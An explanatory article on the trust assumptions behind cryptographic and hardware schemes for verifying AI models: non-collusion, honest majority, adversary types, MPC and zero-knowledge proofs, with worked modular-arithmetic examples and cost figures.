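# Honest-majority and non-collusion assumptions in schemes for verifying AI systems

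## What the schemes check and whom they ask us to trust

Verification schemes for AI systems let an outsider check a claim about a model, such as what it can do or how its developer trained it, without seeing everything behind the claim. Most of them involve other parties, such as a company that runs the computers, a chip maker, an auditor, or sometimes a rival government. Each scheme is safe only if certain of these parties do not secretly work together. Cryptographers call this premise a non-collusion assumption. The related honest-majority assumption is that more than half of the participants follow the rules and keep their secrets.

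In the basic case, an evaluator wants to test a lab's model by asking it questions. The lab will not hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator wants to keep its questions from the lab, which could otherwise train on them, on purpose or by accident, and make the score mean little. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. They define a privacy problem as a case where one side needs something the other wants to keep private, and call it mutual when this happens in both directions. Besides data, an evaluator needs to know which version of the model it is testing, because a lab could show it a cautious version and sell customers a different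 one.

Test questions leak even when nobody means any harm. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models through ordinary queries.

### The cast

The lab is usually the prover, the party whose claim is being checked. The evaluator is the verifier, the party that checks it, though a regulator or a rival state can also fill this role. The host owns or operates the computers on which the check runs. A host can in principle read all the data on its machines. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a host can also run a different program from the one its customer ordered and send back false results.

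When a scheme relies on special hardware, both sides depend on whoever built it, such as a chip maker. One kind of hardware is the enclave, a protected area of a chip whose contents the host is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes another, a device beside the chip that would let the lab and the evaluator each keep their secrets and learn only the final result. States can be provers under a treaty or verifiers of someone else's claim, and they can also order companies on their territory to cooperate.

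The last party is the relying party, such as the public or a third state, which acts on the result without taking part in the check. If the lab and the evaluator agree to publish a flattering score, the relying party gets a false result. Neither of the other two would complain, and no secret leaks against its owner's will.

Rajore and colleagues classified ways of running a secret test by whom the participants have to trust. If the evaluator sends questions to the lab's own interface, the evaluator has to trust the lab, which sees every question. If the evaluator runs the model, which in practice requires that its weights already be public, everyone else has to trust the evaluator to report the score honestly. If a third party receives both the weights and the questions, the lab and the evaluator have to trust it not to leak either. In each arrangement, one dishonest participant can spoil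 the test.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names enclaves, secure multiparty computation (MPC) and zero-knowledge proofs as candidates for verifiable audits. In MPC, several parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing them to each other. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. All three methods still require trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that proofs only relocate trust, and lists what each method relies on. Enclaves require trust in the hardware and its built-in code. Most of the MPC systems the paper compares require that two or three computing parties do not collude. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptography alone, but they are slow to produce. For one very small model, producing the proof took at least tens of thousands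 of times as long as running the model.

### Three guarantees

Collusion can break a scheme's confidentiality by leaking the model's weights or the questions, its correctness by getting a false result accepted as true, or its availability by preventing any result.

Authors tend to concentrate on confidentiality and correctness. Trask and colleagues build their scheme around these two properties, which they call privacy and veracity, and mention only in passing that whoever launches the enclave can switch it off. Scaramuzza and colleagues put denial of service outside their threat model. *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, a note on the US standards institute's request for schemes that divide a cryptographic key among several holders, calls for proofs about properties such as the secrecy of the key and accepts protocols that may abort. Accepting aborts is sensible for keys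 but less so for AI tests, because a lab that expects a bad score has a reason to want the test to abort.

The smallest set of parties who can together defeat a guarantee is its breaking coalition, and one scheme can have a different breaking coalition for each guarantee. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run safety tests inside an enclave and suggest repeating the run on enclaves from several vendors, so that people can later choose which vendor to believe. Repeating the run makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. With three vendors, an attacker has to break all three enclaves to forge a result, since any sound enclave would contradict it, but only one to steal the weights, since every enclave holds them.

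### Counting traitors, and naming them

A corruption threshold of t out of n means that a guarantee holds as long as no more than t of the n participants secretly serve an adversary, so breaking it takes t + 1. NIST's 2019 report *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* distinguishes the number of bad participants a system can tolerate from the number of good ones it needs. The everyday phrase "two-of-three" refers to the number needed. If any two of three servers can rebuild a secret, the secret is safe with one corrupt server but not with two.

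An honest majority means that fewer than half of the participants are corrupt (t < n/2). A scheme for a dishonest majority has to hold even when half or more are corrupt. In the extreme case, it assumes only that at least one participant, no matter which, is honest, which is called the one-honest assumption. With two servers, an honest majority would have to include both, so two-server schemes rely on the one-honest assumption, which for two parties amounts to non-collusion. *Silent Guardians* (2026), on two-server protocols for running decision trees, treats this assumption as unavoidable for privacy, because the servers could recover the whole secret by combining their shares, even though a single share reveals nothing.

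For all these numbers, the participants are interchangeable. Enclave schemes instead assume that two specific parties will not collude. Trask and colleagues state that the host and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break their scheme's guarantees. Adding hosts does not strengthen such a scheme if they all use the same maker's chips. Assessing the assumption requires knowledge of two particular companies, their contracts and their governments, rather than an estimate of how likely any t + 1 out of n participants are to conspire.

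It also matters whether the named parties are separate companies. Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, using chips from Intel and NVIDIA. Google supplied the model and the cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, a statement of which software the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues concede that this requires more trust in Google. An evaluator in that position has less reason to count two independent parties than the general argument suggests.

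### Three kinds of adversary

How dishonest parties behave matters as much as how many there are. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes the two classic types of adversary and adds a third between them.

A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. In an AI evaluation, this could be a server that runs the test as instructed but keeps a log of the messages and later compares it with another server's log. Aumann and Lindell consider the semi-honest assumption suitable only where the parties essentially trust each other, but Rajore and colleagues note that the most efficient MPC systems for testing AI models rely on it.

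A malicious adversary cheats in any way it can. An example is a state that makes its server return false answers to wreck an inspection and is willing to be blamed for it.

A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes much of business, politics and diplomacy, and it also seems to fit a lab that would swap in a tamer version of its model if spot checks were rare enough. Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε: if a strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties catch the cheat with probability at least ε · p. Suppose a successful cheat gains G, while a cheat who gets caught gains nothing and loses L. Cheating is then worthwhile only if (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. To deter cheating, the loss must be at least as large as the gain when ε = 1/2, but only one ninth as large when ε = 9/10.

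The number of corrupt participants a scheme can tolerate also depends on the type of adversary. Cryptographers have known since 1988 that n participants with private channels between them can perform any joint computation with perfect security if fewer than n/2 are semi-honest adversaries, or if fewer than n/3 are malicious. By that strict standard, three servers can tolerate one semi-honest adversary but no malicious ones.

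### Three servers and seven coalitions

Suppose a lab splits a model's weights into shares for three servers, A, B and C. For simplicity, each server computes its answer from its own share alone, and the evaluator combines the answers into a score. Under a two-of-three rule, any two shares are enough to rebuild the weights and any two answers are enough to determine the score. An all-three rule requires all three shares or answers instead. In this example, honest servers always reply, no one checks individual answers, and confidentiality covers only the weights.

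| Who colludes | Two-of-three rule | All-three rule |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, B alone or C alone | Defeats availability, by sending a false answer; silence does no harm | Defeats correctness and availability |
| A and B, A and C, or B and C | Defeat confidentiality, correctness and availability | Defeat correctness and availability |
| A, B and C | Defeat confidentiality, correctness and availability | Defeat confidentiality, correctness and availability |

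In the two-of-three column, the honest answers behave like points on a straight line, and the line gives the score. If only A lies, the three points no longer line up. The evaluator notices but cannot tell which point is false, so it gets no score. With a fourth server, it could identify the false point because the other three would still line up. If A and B collude, they know the whole line and can work out what C will answer. They can then choose a false line that also passes through C's point, so that C's honest answer is consistent with their false ones. The scheme also depends on honest servers replying. If C is offline, A can lie without B's help, since any two points fit some line.

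The all-three rule protects the weights even if two parties are dishonest, but it leaves no spare answer to check the others against. Any three answers produce some score, so one dishonest party can shift the result. NIST describes the same pattern for a digital signature that needs three key holders. Secrecy holds even if two holders are compromised, but one compromised holder is enough to break availability and, by default, correctness.

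If each server attached a proof to its answer, the outcomes in the table would change. Under the two-of-three rule, a single server that sent a false answer would have no more effect than one that sent nothing, because the evaluator could discard the false answer and use the other two. Under the all-three rule, a false score could no longer pass, but one server could still block the result. *Silent Guardians* notes that if all the servers take part in a joint zero-knowledge proof, they cannot alter the output undetected, even if they all collude. Colluding servers can still pool their shares and read the secret.

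The table does not include the lab, although the lab dealt out the shares. NIST notes that such a dealer usually does not count among the n participants. If the lab splits the wrong model into shares, correctness fails even when every server is honest, unless something ties the shares to the model the lab sells.

The all-three rule has failed in practice, even among experts. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the election (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). For the rerun it required only two of the three parts, so two trustees can now collude in the ways the old rule prevented.

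### Why non-collusion is not like a hard problem in mathematics

Most cryptography assumes that some calculation would take far too long to carry out. Advances in computing can make that assumption false, and Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a large enough quantum computer would break several of the proof systems in common use. But two companies can break a non-collusion assumption just by agreeing to collude, so the case for it has to come from their incentives and the institutions around them.

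*MORSE* (2024), a scheme for computing on data split between two cloud providers, gives the usual argument that the providers won't collude. A provider that passes its share to the other also hands over evidence of a data leak. The other could take that evidence to court and then win the leaker's customers. This argument is plausible for two rivals with ordinary commercial data, but much weaker where both would gain more from the secret data than from exposing each other, or where one government can give orders to both. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) observes that competitors often collude for the extra profit, and describes a secret contract by which one cloud company could bribe another to do so.

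Incentives also change. Two providers may be rivals on the day of the test and have the same owner three years later. This hardly matters for correctness, because a false score has to get past the evaluator during the test. But if both companies have kept their shares, they can still combine them to rebuild the weights, so confidentiality requires the non-collusion assumption to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing. NIST describes a partial remedy in which fresh shares are issued at intervals and the old ones discarded, but it depends on the holders deleting the old shares.

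Collusion may also leave no evidence. A missing result is obvious at once, and a second run can expose a false one. But if two servers follow the protocol and compare their shares afterwards, the score is unchanged and honest participants see no message that reveals the collusion, so a deterrence factor offers no protection. NIST warns that a breach of a key's confidentiality may often be undetectable. A long record without known collusion is therefore much weaker evidence about confidentiality than about correctness or availability.

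## Splitting a model and its test among several servers

MPC lets the servers run a model on shares of its weights, without putting the weights back together. Reassembling them would defeat most of the purpose of splitting them. The lab splits every weight, and the evaluator splits every question in the same way. Each server computes with its own shares, exchanging messages with the others. The servers end up with shares of the model's answers, or of a score, and combine only those.

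### Sharing a number

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the best-known way to split a number. Its arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 97, so the count starts again at 0 after 96, and 110 becomes 13. Suppose the lab wants to share a weight of 42 among three servers. It picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line 42 + 17x. Servers A, B and C get the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. The secret, 42, is the height at x = 0.

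Any two servers can reconstruct the line. A and B hold 59 and 76, so the line rises by 17 per step and its value one step before 59 is 42. A and C calculate a rise of 34 over two steps, which also gives 42, as do the values held by B and C. A alone learns nothing about the secret. Its 59 fits a secret of 42 with a slope of 17 or a secret of 58 with a slope of 1, and each of the 97 possible secrets fits with exactly one slope. Since the lab chose the slope at random, all 97 remain as likely as they were before, however much computing power A has. To protect the weight from two corrupt servers, the lab would use a parabola instead of a line, because a parabola takes three points to determine.

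### Calculating with shares

Suppose the evaluator's question contains the number 2. The evaluator shares it using a line with a slope of 5, so the servers get 7, 12 and 17. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own two shares, without sending a message. The results are 66, 88 and 13, and the line through them starts at 44, which is 42 + 2.

Multiplication requires all three servers. Each server multiplies its two shares, which gives 25, 39 and 29 modulo 97. These results lie on a parabola, since the product of two lines contains an x² term. The parabola's value at x = 0 is the correct product, 84, which can be calculated from the three results as 3 × 25 − 3 × 39 + 29 = −13, or 84 modulo 97. A further multiplication would raise the degree again, and three servers would no longer be enough.

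The servers therefore turn the parabola back into a line. Each server uses a fresh random slope to split its product into three new shares. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other two servers. Each server then combines the three shares it holds with the same formula: three times the share from A, minus three times the share from B, plus the share from C. If the fresh slopes are 10, 3 and 20, the servers end up with 28, 69 and 13, which lie on a line that starts at 84.

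Hiding a secret from t corrupt servers takes a curve of degree t. The product of two such curves has degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 servers to recover. The method therefore works only if a majority of the servers are honest.

A neural network layer consists mostly of additions and multiplications. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The servers can add up thousands of products before they turn the result back into a line, so the whole sum takes one exchange of messages. They handle fractions by scaling them up and rounding to whole numbers. The non-linear function is harder because it depends on whether a number is negative, which no server knows, and computing this without revealing it takes several rounds of messages. Multiplications take most of the time in ordinary computing,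 but Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that the non-linear steps take most of it under MPC.

### Two servers, and the dealer who may stand behind them

Two servers cannot recover a parabola, so they multiply in another way, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. They need a stock of random triples a, b and c, where c = ab, shared so that neither server knows the numbers. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal x − a and y − b, which look random to them. Each can then compute its share of the product from the formula

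xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

With x = 42, y = 2, a = 30 and b = 90, c is 81 modulo 97, and the servers reveal 12 and 9. The formula gives 81 + 1080 + 270 + 108 = 1539, which is again 84 modulo 97.

The two servers can make the triples together with slow cryptography, or a third party, called the dealer, can make them and hand them out. The dealer is easy to overlook because it takes no part in the test itself. But it knows a, and each server sees x − a, so the dealer and either server can together work out x. The two servers can also work out x by pooling their shares. Any two of the three parties can therefore break confidentiality, just as with three servers and Shamir's lines, so keeping the data secret still requires an honest majority among the three.

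### What each threshold buys

Four results from the late 1980s and 2012 establish how many corrupt participants a protocol can withstand. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson (1988) used the kind of sharing shown above. Tal Rabin and Ben-Or (1989) added a way for participants to check each other's shares. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Wigderson (1987) relied on cryptography and had participants prove in zero knowledge that each message followed the rules. Ivan Damgård, Valerio Pastro, Nigel Smart and Sarah Zakarias (2012) designed SPDZ, a fast protocol that tolerates a dishonest majority.

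| Result | Corrupt participants it withstands | With three servers | What honest participants get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson | Fewer than n/2, semi-honest | 1 | Secrecy and a correct result | Private channels |
| Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson | Fewer than n/3, malicious | 0 | Secrecy and a correct result that nobody can block | Private channels |
| Rabin and Ben-Or | Fewer than n/2, malicious | 1 | The same, with a tiny chance of error | Private channels and a broadcast channel |
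| Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson | Any number, semi-honest | 2 | Secrecy and a correct result | Hard cryptographic problems |
| Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson | Fewer than n/2, malicious | 1 | Secrecy and a correct result that nobody can block | Hard cryptographic problems and a broadcast channel |
| SPDZ | Up to n − 1, malicious | 2 | Secrecy, and either a correct result or none | Hard cryptographic problems and triples made in advance |

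A broadcast channel guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Without one, a cheat can tell different participants different things.

No protocol can guarantee that everyone gets the result if half or more of the participants may be malicious. Richard Cleve proved this in 1986 for a task as simple as tossing a coin. *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC*, by Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues, gives a short argument for protocols that end by decrypting a result. Suppose three servers hold parts of the key and two may be corrupt. If those two stop responding, the third must be able to decrypt alone. Any two servers might be the corrupt ones, so every server must have this ability, and a corrupt server could then decrypt everything by itself. The paper's own protocol needs an honest majority only for the decryption step, where a single committee does a small, fixed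 amount of work. Committees with as few as one honest member can do the heavy computation.

Cleve's result matters for AI tests because a corrupt participant may learn the score first and then stop. A lab that runs one of two servers could see a bad score, cut the connection and leave the evaluator with nothing. The protocol can avoid this by delivering the score only to the evaluator. The lab can still pull out, but only before it knows how the model did.

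SPDZ catches false results with a hidden tag. The servers hold shares of a secret key α that none of them knows. For every secret value x, they also hold shares of the product αx, which is the tag. A server that shifts x by d must shift the tag by αd to avoid detection, and it can only guess αd. Modulo 97, the guess would be right once in 97 tries, and with the large moduli in real systems it would almost never be right. Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* that the tag shows someone cheated but not who, so the servers can only abort.

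A lab that wants to avoid a bad score could benefit from an abort that doesn't reveal who caused it. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that an audit identify whoever disrupts it. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with two servers, an early method of doing this took about 800 times as long as ordinary SPDZ software, and that a newer one takes about 20 times as long. Their own method also lets the computation continue after someone cheats, but it adds a third party that must follow the rules and not collude with any server. This party helps the honest servers recover a cheating server's share. With n servers, the method withstands n − 2 cheats instead of n − 1, because opening the shares of n − 1 cheats would let the last server read the secret.

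### What it costs to drop the honest majority

Das and colleagues collected results from 62 systems that run transformers, the type of network behind language models, on hidden data. The table gives their figures for producing one token (a word or part of a word). Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token.

| Arrangement | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Traffic per token | Projection for 70 billion parameters |
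|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, honest majority | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB |
| Two servers | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB |
| Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds, not counting the dealer's work | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 seconds, 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys |

On these figures, two servers take five times as long as three and need almost three times the traffic. The actual difference is uncertain because the systems ran on different hardware and networks. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. Their three-server figure also comes from PUMA, a 2023 system. *CipherPrune* (2025) reports running 2.8 to 4.6 times as fast as PUMA with three servers, but on much smaller models and partly by skipping tokens that seem unimportant.

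The arrangement with a dealer has improved more recently. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on a 64-token input in 10.6 seconds. The dealer's keys took up 160 GB, and every run needs new ones. By default, their system hides only the questions and treats the weights as public, so testing a secret model would require more resources. Keys are the main obstacle to larger models. For 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues estimate that moving the keys over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the computation that uses them.

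These speeds might suit some tests. A thousand multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take a 70-billion-parameter model about 19 days on one set of three servers, or about 96 days on two, not counting the time to read the questions. Testers could shorten this by running questions in parallel, but that helps much less when a task takes the model many steps, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 27 minutes per token, a 100,000-token task would take about five years. No conventional system that Das and colleagues surveyed has run a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with more than 13 billion parameters, while production models have passed a trillion.

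Keeping the servers in separate places slows them down further. The three-server figure comes from machines on a 20-gigabit local network, but organizations that do not trust each other would probably keep their servers in different buildings or even different countries. Das and colleagues calculate that moving the data for a single token of a 70-billion-parameter model over a 100-megabit connection would take between 24 and 77 minutes. Ma and colleagues project that one run of BERT-base, a small language model, would go from 3.4 seconds on a local network to 9.9 seconds over a longer connection. Putting all the servers in one data center would save time, but it would also give the data center's owner physical access to every share.

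Most of these systems protect only against semi-honest adversaries. Das and colleagues count 55 such systems out of 62, and only four that withstand malicious adversaries. A single server in a semi-honest system can change the score by returning false values. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects against malicious parties with three servers. *SMASH*, another system of this kind, reports that its predecessors suffered a "performance collapse" on large models.

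Many systems also change the model to make it faster. Only seven of the 62 run the model exactly, while 40 approximate parts of it and 14 alter its design. A customer who wants a private answer may not mind, but an evaluator wants to know about the model the lab sells. The effect on scores can be small. Ma and colleagues found that their rounding moved the score by at most 0.6 percentage points across 13 combinations of small models and standard tests. An evaluator could compare the original and changed models on public questions before relying on a secret test.

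### When the lab and the evaluator run the servers

The lab and the evaluator can avoid outside servers by running one server each. Neither can then learn the other's secret without breaking the protocol, and collusion can't expose the weights or the questions unless their owner takes part. Confidentiality therefore no longer depends on assuming that others won't collude, which is a strong reason to accept the slower two-server protocols.

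Microsoft researchers built EzPC, software for this purpose. In a trial described in Microsoft's *EzPC*, a Stanford team supplied a model with 7 million parameters that detects lung diseases in chest X-rays, and CARING, a research center for medical imaging, supplied 500 labeled patient images. They measured the model's accuracy without exchanging the model or the images. Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as usual, and the whole test took five days and cost less than $100. If Stanford and CARING each controlled their own machine, they did not have to trust a third party to keep their secrets apart. But the computation ran on two cloud machines, and a cloud company that hosted both could in principle have combined their contents.

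Rajore and colleagues used EzPC in the same way for private benchmarking, their term for testing language models on secret questions. Both sides have to know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together). With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each question took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds when a trusted third party ran the model openly. At that rate, the test's 5,153 questions would take about 18 hours and generate about 199 terabytes of traffic.

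The timings that Rajore and colleagues give for this option come from SIGMA, the system behind the dealer row in the cost table. They present the option as one in which the participants need not trust anyone, but SIGMA needs someone to make its keys. That party could collude with the lab to read the evaluator's questions, or with the evaluator to read the weights. The lab and the evaluator could make the keys jointly instead, but the 12 seconds would not include the time that takes. Both machines in this trial also ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a dishonest host could have broken confidentiality by itself.

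### The right weights and the right questions

MPC guarantees that the result follows from the inputs, but not that the lab supplied the weights of the model it sells. Lycklama and colleagues note that audits in general have this problem, because a participant can change its data, by mistake or on purpose, between the original computation and the audit. The audit then covers different data from the data originally used.

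The usual remedy is a commitment, a short value published by the lab that fixes the weights without revealing them. During the test, the servers check that their shares match it. Customers also need to know that their answers come from the committed model. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, training produces a receipt that ties the model to its training data, and each use of the model adds the customer's input and the model's answer to the receipt. A customer who later asks for an audit can use the receipt to make sure that everyone supplies the same data and model as before. The system requires at least one honest party among those that provide inputs or receive results, and at least one honest server in each phase that uses MPC.

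Receipts also require the lab to take part whenever customers use the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defenses for AI models sold as online services. Customers could not use any of the cryptographic or hardware defenses against a dishonest provider without the provider's help. A lab with something to hide would not volunteer, so a regulator probably has to make commitments and receipts a condition of selling the model.

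The evaluator can cheat in the same way, by showing an auditor good questions and then using poor ones in the test. Rajore and colleagues propose that the evaluator first commit to every question, after which the auditor inspects a random sample. If fewer than 95% of the questions are good, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains only good ones is at most about 0.6%. The evaluator later proves that the test used the committed set. But the auditor learns 100 of the secret questions and could pass them to the lab.

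### Convincing people who did not take part

The guarantees in the table of thresholds protect only honest participants. When the lab and the evaluator run the only two servers, the protocol protects each from the other, but the public still has to trust that at least one of them is honest.

Carsten Baum, Ivan Damgård and Claudio Orlandi addressed this in 2014 with publicly auditable MPC. The participants post commitments to their inputs on a public bulletin board. Anyone can calculate with these commitments; for example, adding the commitments to x and y gives a commitment to x + y. The participants also post commitments to their random triples, along with the values x − a and y − b that they reveal for each multiplication. An outsider can then repeat the computation on the commitments, without seeing the secrets, to get a commitment to the correct result. If the servers announce any other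 result, it will not match this commitment. This check works even if all the servers collude, although keeping the inputs secret still requires one honest server.

Outsiders must agree on what the bulletin board contains. Bhadauria and colleagues note that building the board like a blockchain requires an honest majority of the board's operators, rather than of the servers. The method also cannot show outsiders whether the test was worth running. A lab and an evaluator who collude can commit to easy questions, compute the score correctly and pass every public check. The public therefore needs a reason to trust the questions, such as a random check by an auditor whom neither side controls.

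### Who has run the servers in practice

Research trials provide little evidence about whether separate parties would collude, because one company often owns all the machines. Wang and colleagues placed their three servers in three regions of Amazon's cloud. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested protocols for 11 to 63 parties on 11 servers from Alibaba Cloud. These trials measured speed, which doesn't depend on who owns the machines, but in both, the cloud provider could have gathered enough shares to read the secrets.

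Real deployments have had to find separate operators. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used MPC to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Three servers computed the market price from the farmers' secret bids, and any two operators could have read the bids by colluding. Danisco, the only company that bought the beets, ran one server, the growers' association ran another, and the research project that built the system ran the third. Danisco could have used the bids to learn how cheaply each farmer could produce and to push for lower prices. The association existed to prevent that, so the two had good reason not to collude. The researchers had no such conflict of interest with either, so the farmers had to trust them not to help Danisco.

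An AI test could follow the same pattern, with one server each for the lab, the evaluator and a third party. It would have the speed of a three-server protocol, but the lab and the evaluator would each have to trust the third party not to help the other. Frontier weights are worth far more than farmers' bids, so the third party would face more temptation and pressure to collude.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a public-private partnership, used MPC to study the gap between men's and women's pay without seeing any single employer's payroll. Sixty-nine employers took part in 2016. Each employer's browser added random numbers to its payroll figures, then sent the disguised figures to Boston University and the random numbers, encrypted, to the council. Together the two could compute the totals, but by colluding they could also have uncovered each employer's data. They were partners in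 the project and had no conflicting interests to discourage them from colluding. Employers relied on the reputations of both institutions and on the fact that neither had much use for an individual company's payroll.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, splits usage reports from browsers or phones between servers that compute only totals. Mozilla first tried it in Firefox in 2018 but ran both servers, so the trial tested the software but offered no protection against Mozilla. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to collect statistics from their exposure-notification system. The Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service, ran one server, and the US National Cancer Institute ran the other. The two had different funders and missions, and neither made money from the data. But both were in the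 United States, a weakness that would matter more if a foreign government had to entrust them with the weights of its country's best model.

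## Proofs that a model was trained or scored as claimed

MPC always needs someone to run the second server. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab can run the model alone and send the evaluator a score with evidence that it is correct. The lab first commits to the weights, then proves that the committed weights give the claimed score on the test questions. For training, the lab can similarly commit to the data and prove that each step turned one set of weights into the next.

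### Proving a sum

Most of a neural network's computation is long sums of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that most provers for large models handle these sums with a method called sumcheck. A small example, again modulo 97, shows how it works.

Suppose the lab has committed to two weights, 42 and 10, and the evaluator's question contains the numbers 2 and 3. The correct sum is 42 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 114, or 17 modulo 97. The line 42 − 32x passes through the lab's two weights at x = 0 and x = 1, and the line 2 + x passes through the evaluator's two numbers at the same points. Multiplying the lines gives the curve 84 − 22x − 32x², whose heights at 0 and 1 are the two products, 84 and 30. The lab sends this curve, and the evaluator checks that the two heights sum to 17 modulo 97.

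The evaluator then picks a random point, say x = 5, where the curve has a height of 47. Using the commitment, the lab proves that its own line has a height of 76 there. The evaluator's line has a height of 7, and 76 × 7 is indeed 47 modulo 97. If the lab had claimed a sum of 18, it would have had to send a different curve. Two such curves meet in at most two places, so the evaluator would detect the lie at 95 or more of the 97 possible points. Real systems use such large numbers that the chance of a lie going undetected is negligible. A sum of a billion products takes about 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

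In this bare version, the evaluator learns the number 76, a fact about the weights. Zero-knowledge versions mask such values. For non-linear functions, both sides agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the lab proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

The lab must send its curve before it knows the evaluator's point. If it knew that the evaluator would pick 5, it could send a false curve that adds up to 18 and still has a height of 47 at that point. An evaluator who reveals its choices early can help the lab produce a convincing record of a false proof, so anyone who reads the record later has to trust the evaluator. The usual remedy is to calculate the point from the lab's own messages with a hash function, whose output the lab cannot steer. Anyone can then check the proof, and the lab and the evaluator cannot fake it together. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues,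 2026) presents such a system for language models and reports that it is about as efficient as the best interactive ones.

### What the evaluator no longer has to trust

These proofs don't need a second server, and the host does not have to be honest for the result to be correct. If a cloud company runs the wrong program or changes a weight, the proof fails. The company can still refuse to run the test, and it can read the weights, since whoever computes the proof needs them. But a lab can compute the proof on its own machines, and then no coalition of outsiders can reconstruct the weights from shares.

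The evaluator's questions get much less protection than the weights, because the lab has to see the questions to run the model on them. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for proving how well a finished model scores, the evaluator sends the test text to the lab and the proof hides only the weights. The evaluator can't safely reuse those questions on the lab's next model, and any dangerous knowledge in them reaches the lab. An evaluator that needs to keep its questions secret is better off with MPC, if it can accept the slower speed.

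### How long proofs take

The table combines figures that Xia et al. and Liang et al. collected. The systems ran on different hardware, so only large differences mean much.

| What the lab proves | System | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Generated text | DeepProve (2026) | 124–270 million | 0.3–0.7 seconds per token |
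| Generated text | Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |
| Score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT (2026) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| Score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| One training step | ZKAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| One training step | Kaizen (2024) | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step | VeriLoRA (2025) | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |

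Liang and colleagues calculated their totals by adding up the times of operations they had measured separately. At their speed, proving a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a thousand questions of 512 tokens each would take one graphics processor about a day and a half. The lab also has to commit to the weights once per model, which took roughly two minutes per billion parameters. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

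Attestable, a company that sells proofs of inference, reports by far the fastest result. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company had not said which proof system it uses as of August 2026, so outsiders could not check whether a false proof might pass. An evaluator who relied on its proofs would have to trust the company.

Evaluators who can accept weaker guarantees can use much faster checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the lab commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then opens only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. But the lab has to reveal the weights and values along the path.

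Training is harder to prove because each step also includes a backward pass, which works out how to change every weight, and an update, which makes those changes. VeriLoRA can handle large models because it covers only fine-tuning with a small adapter, an add-on that changes while the original weights stay fixed. Even so, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the adapter's size.

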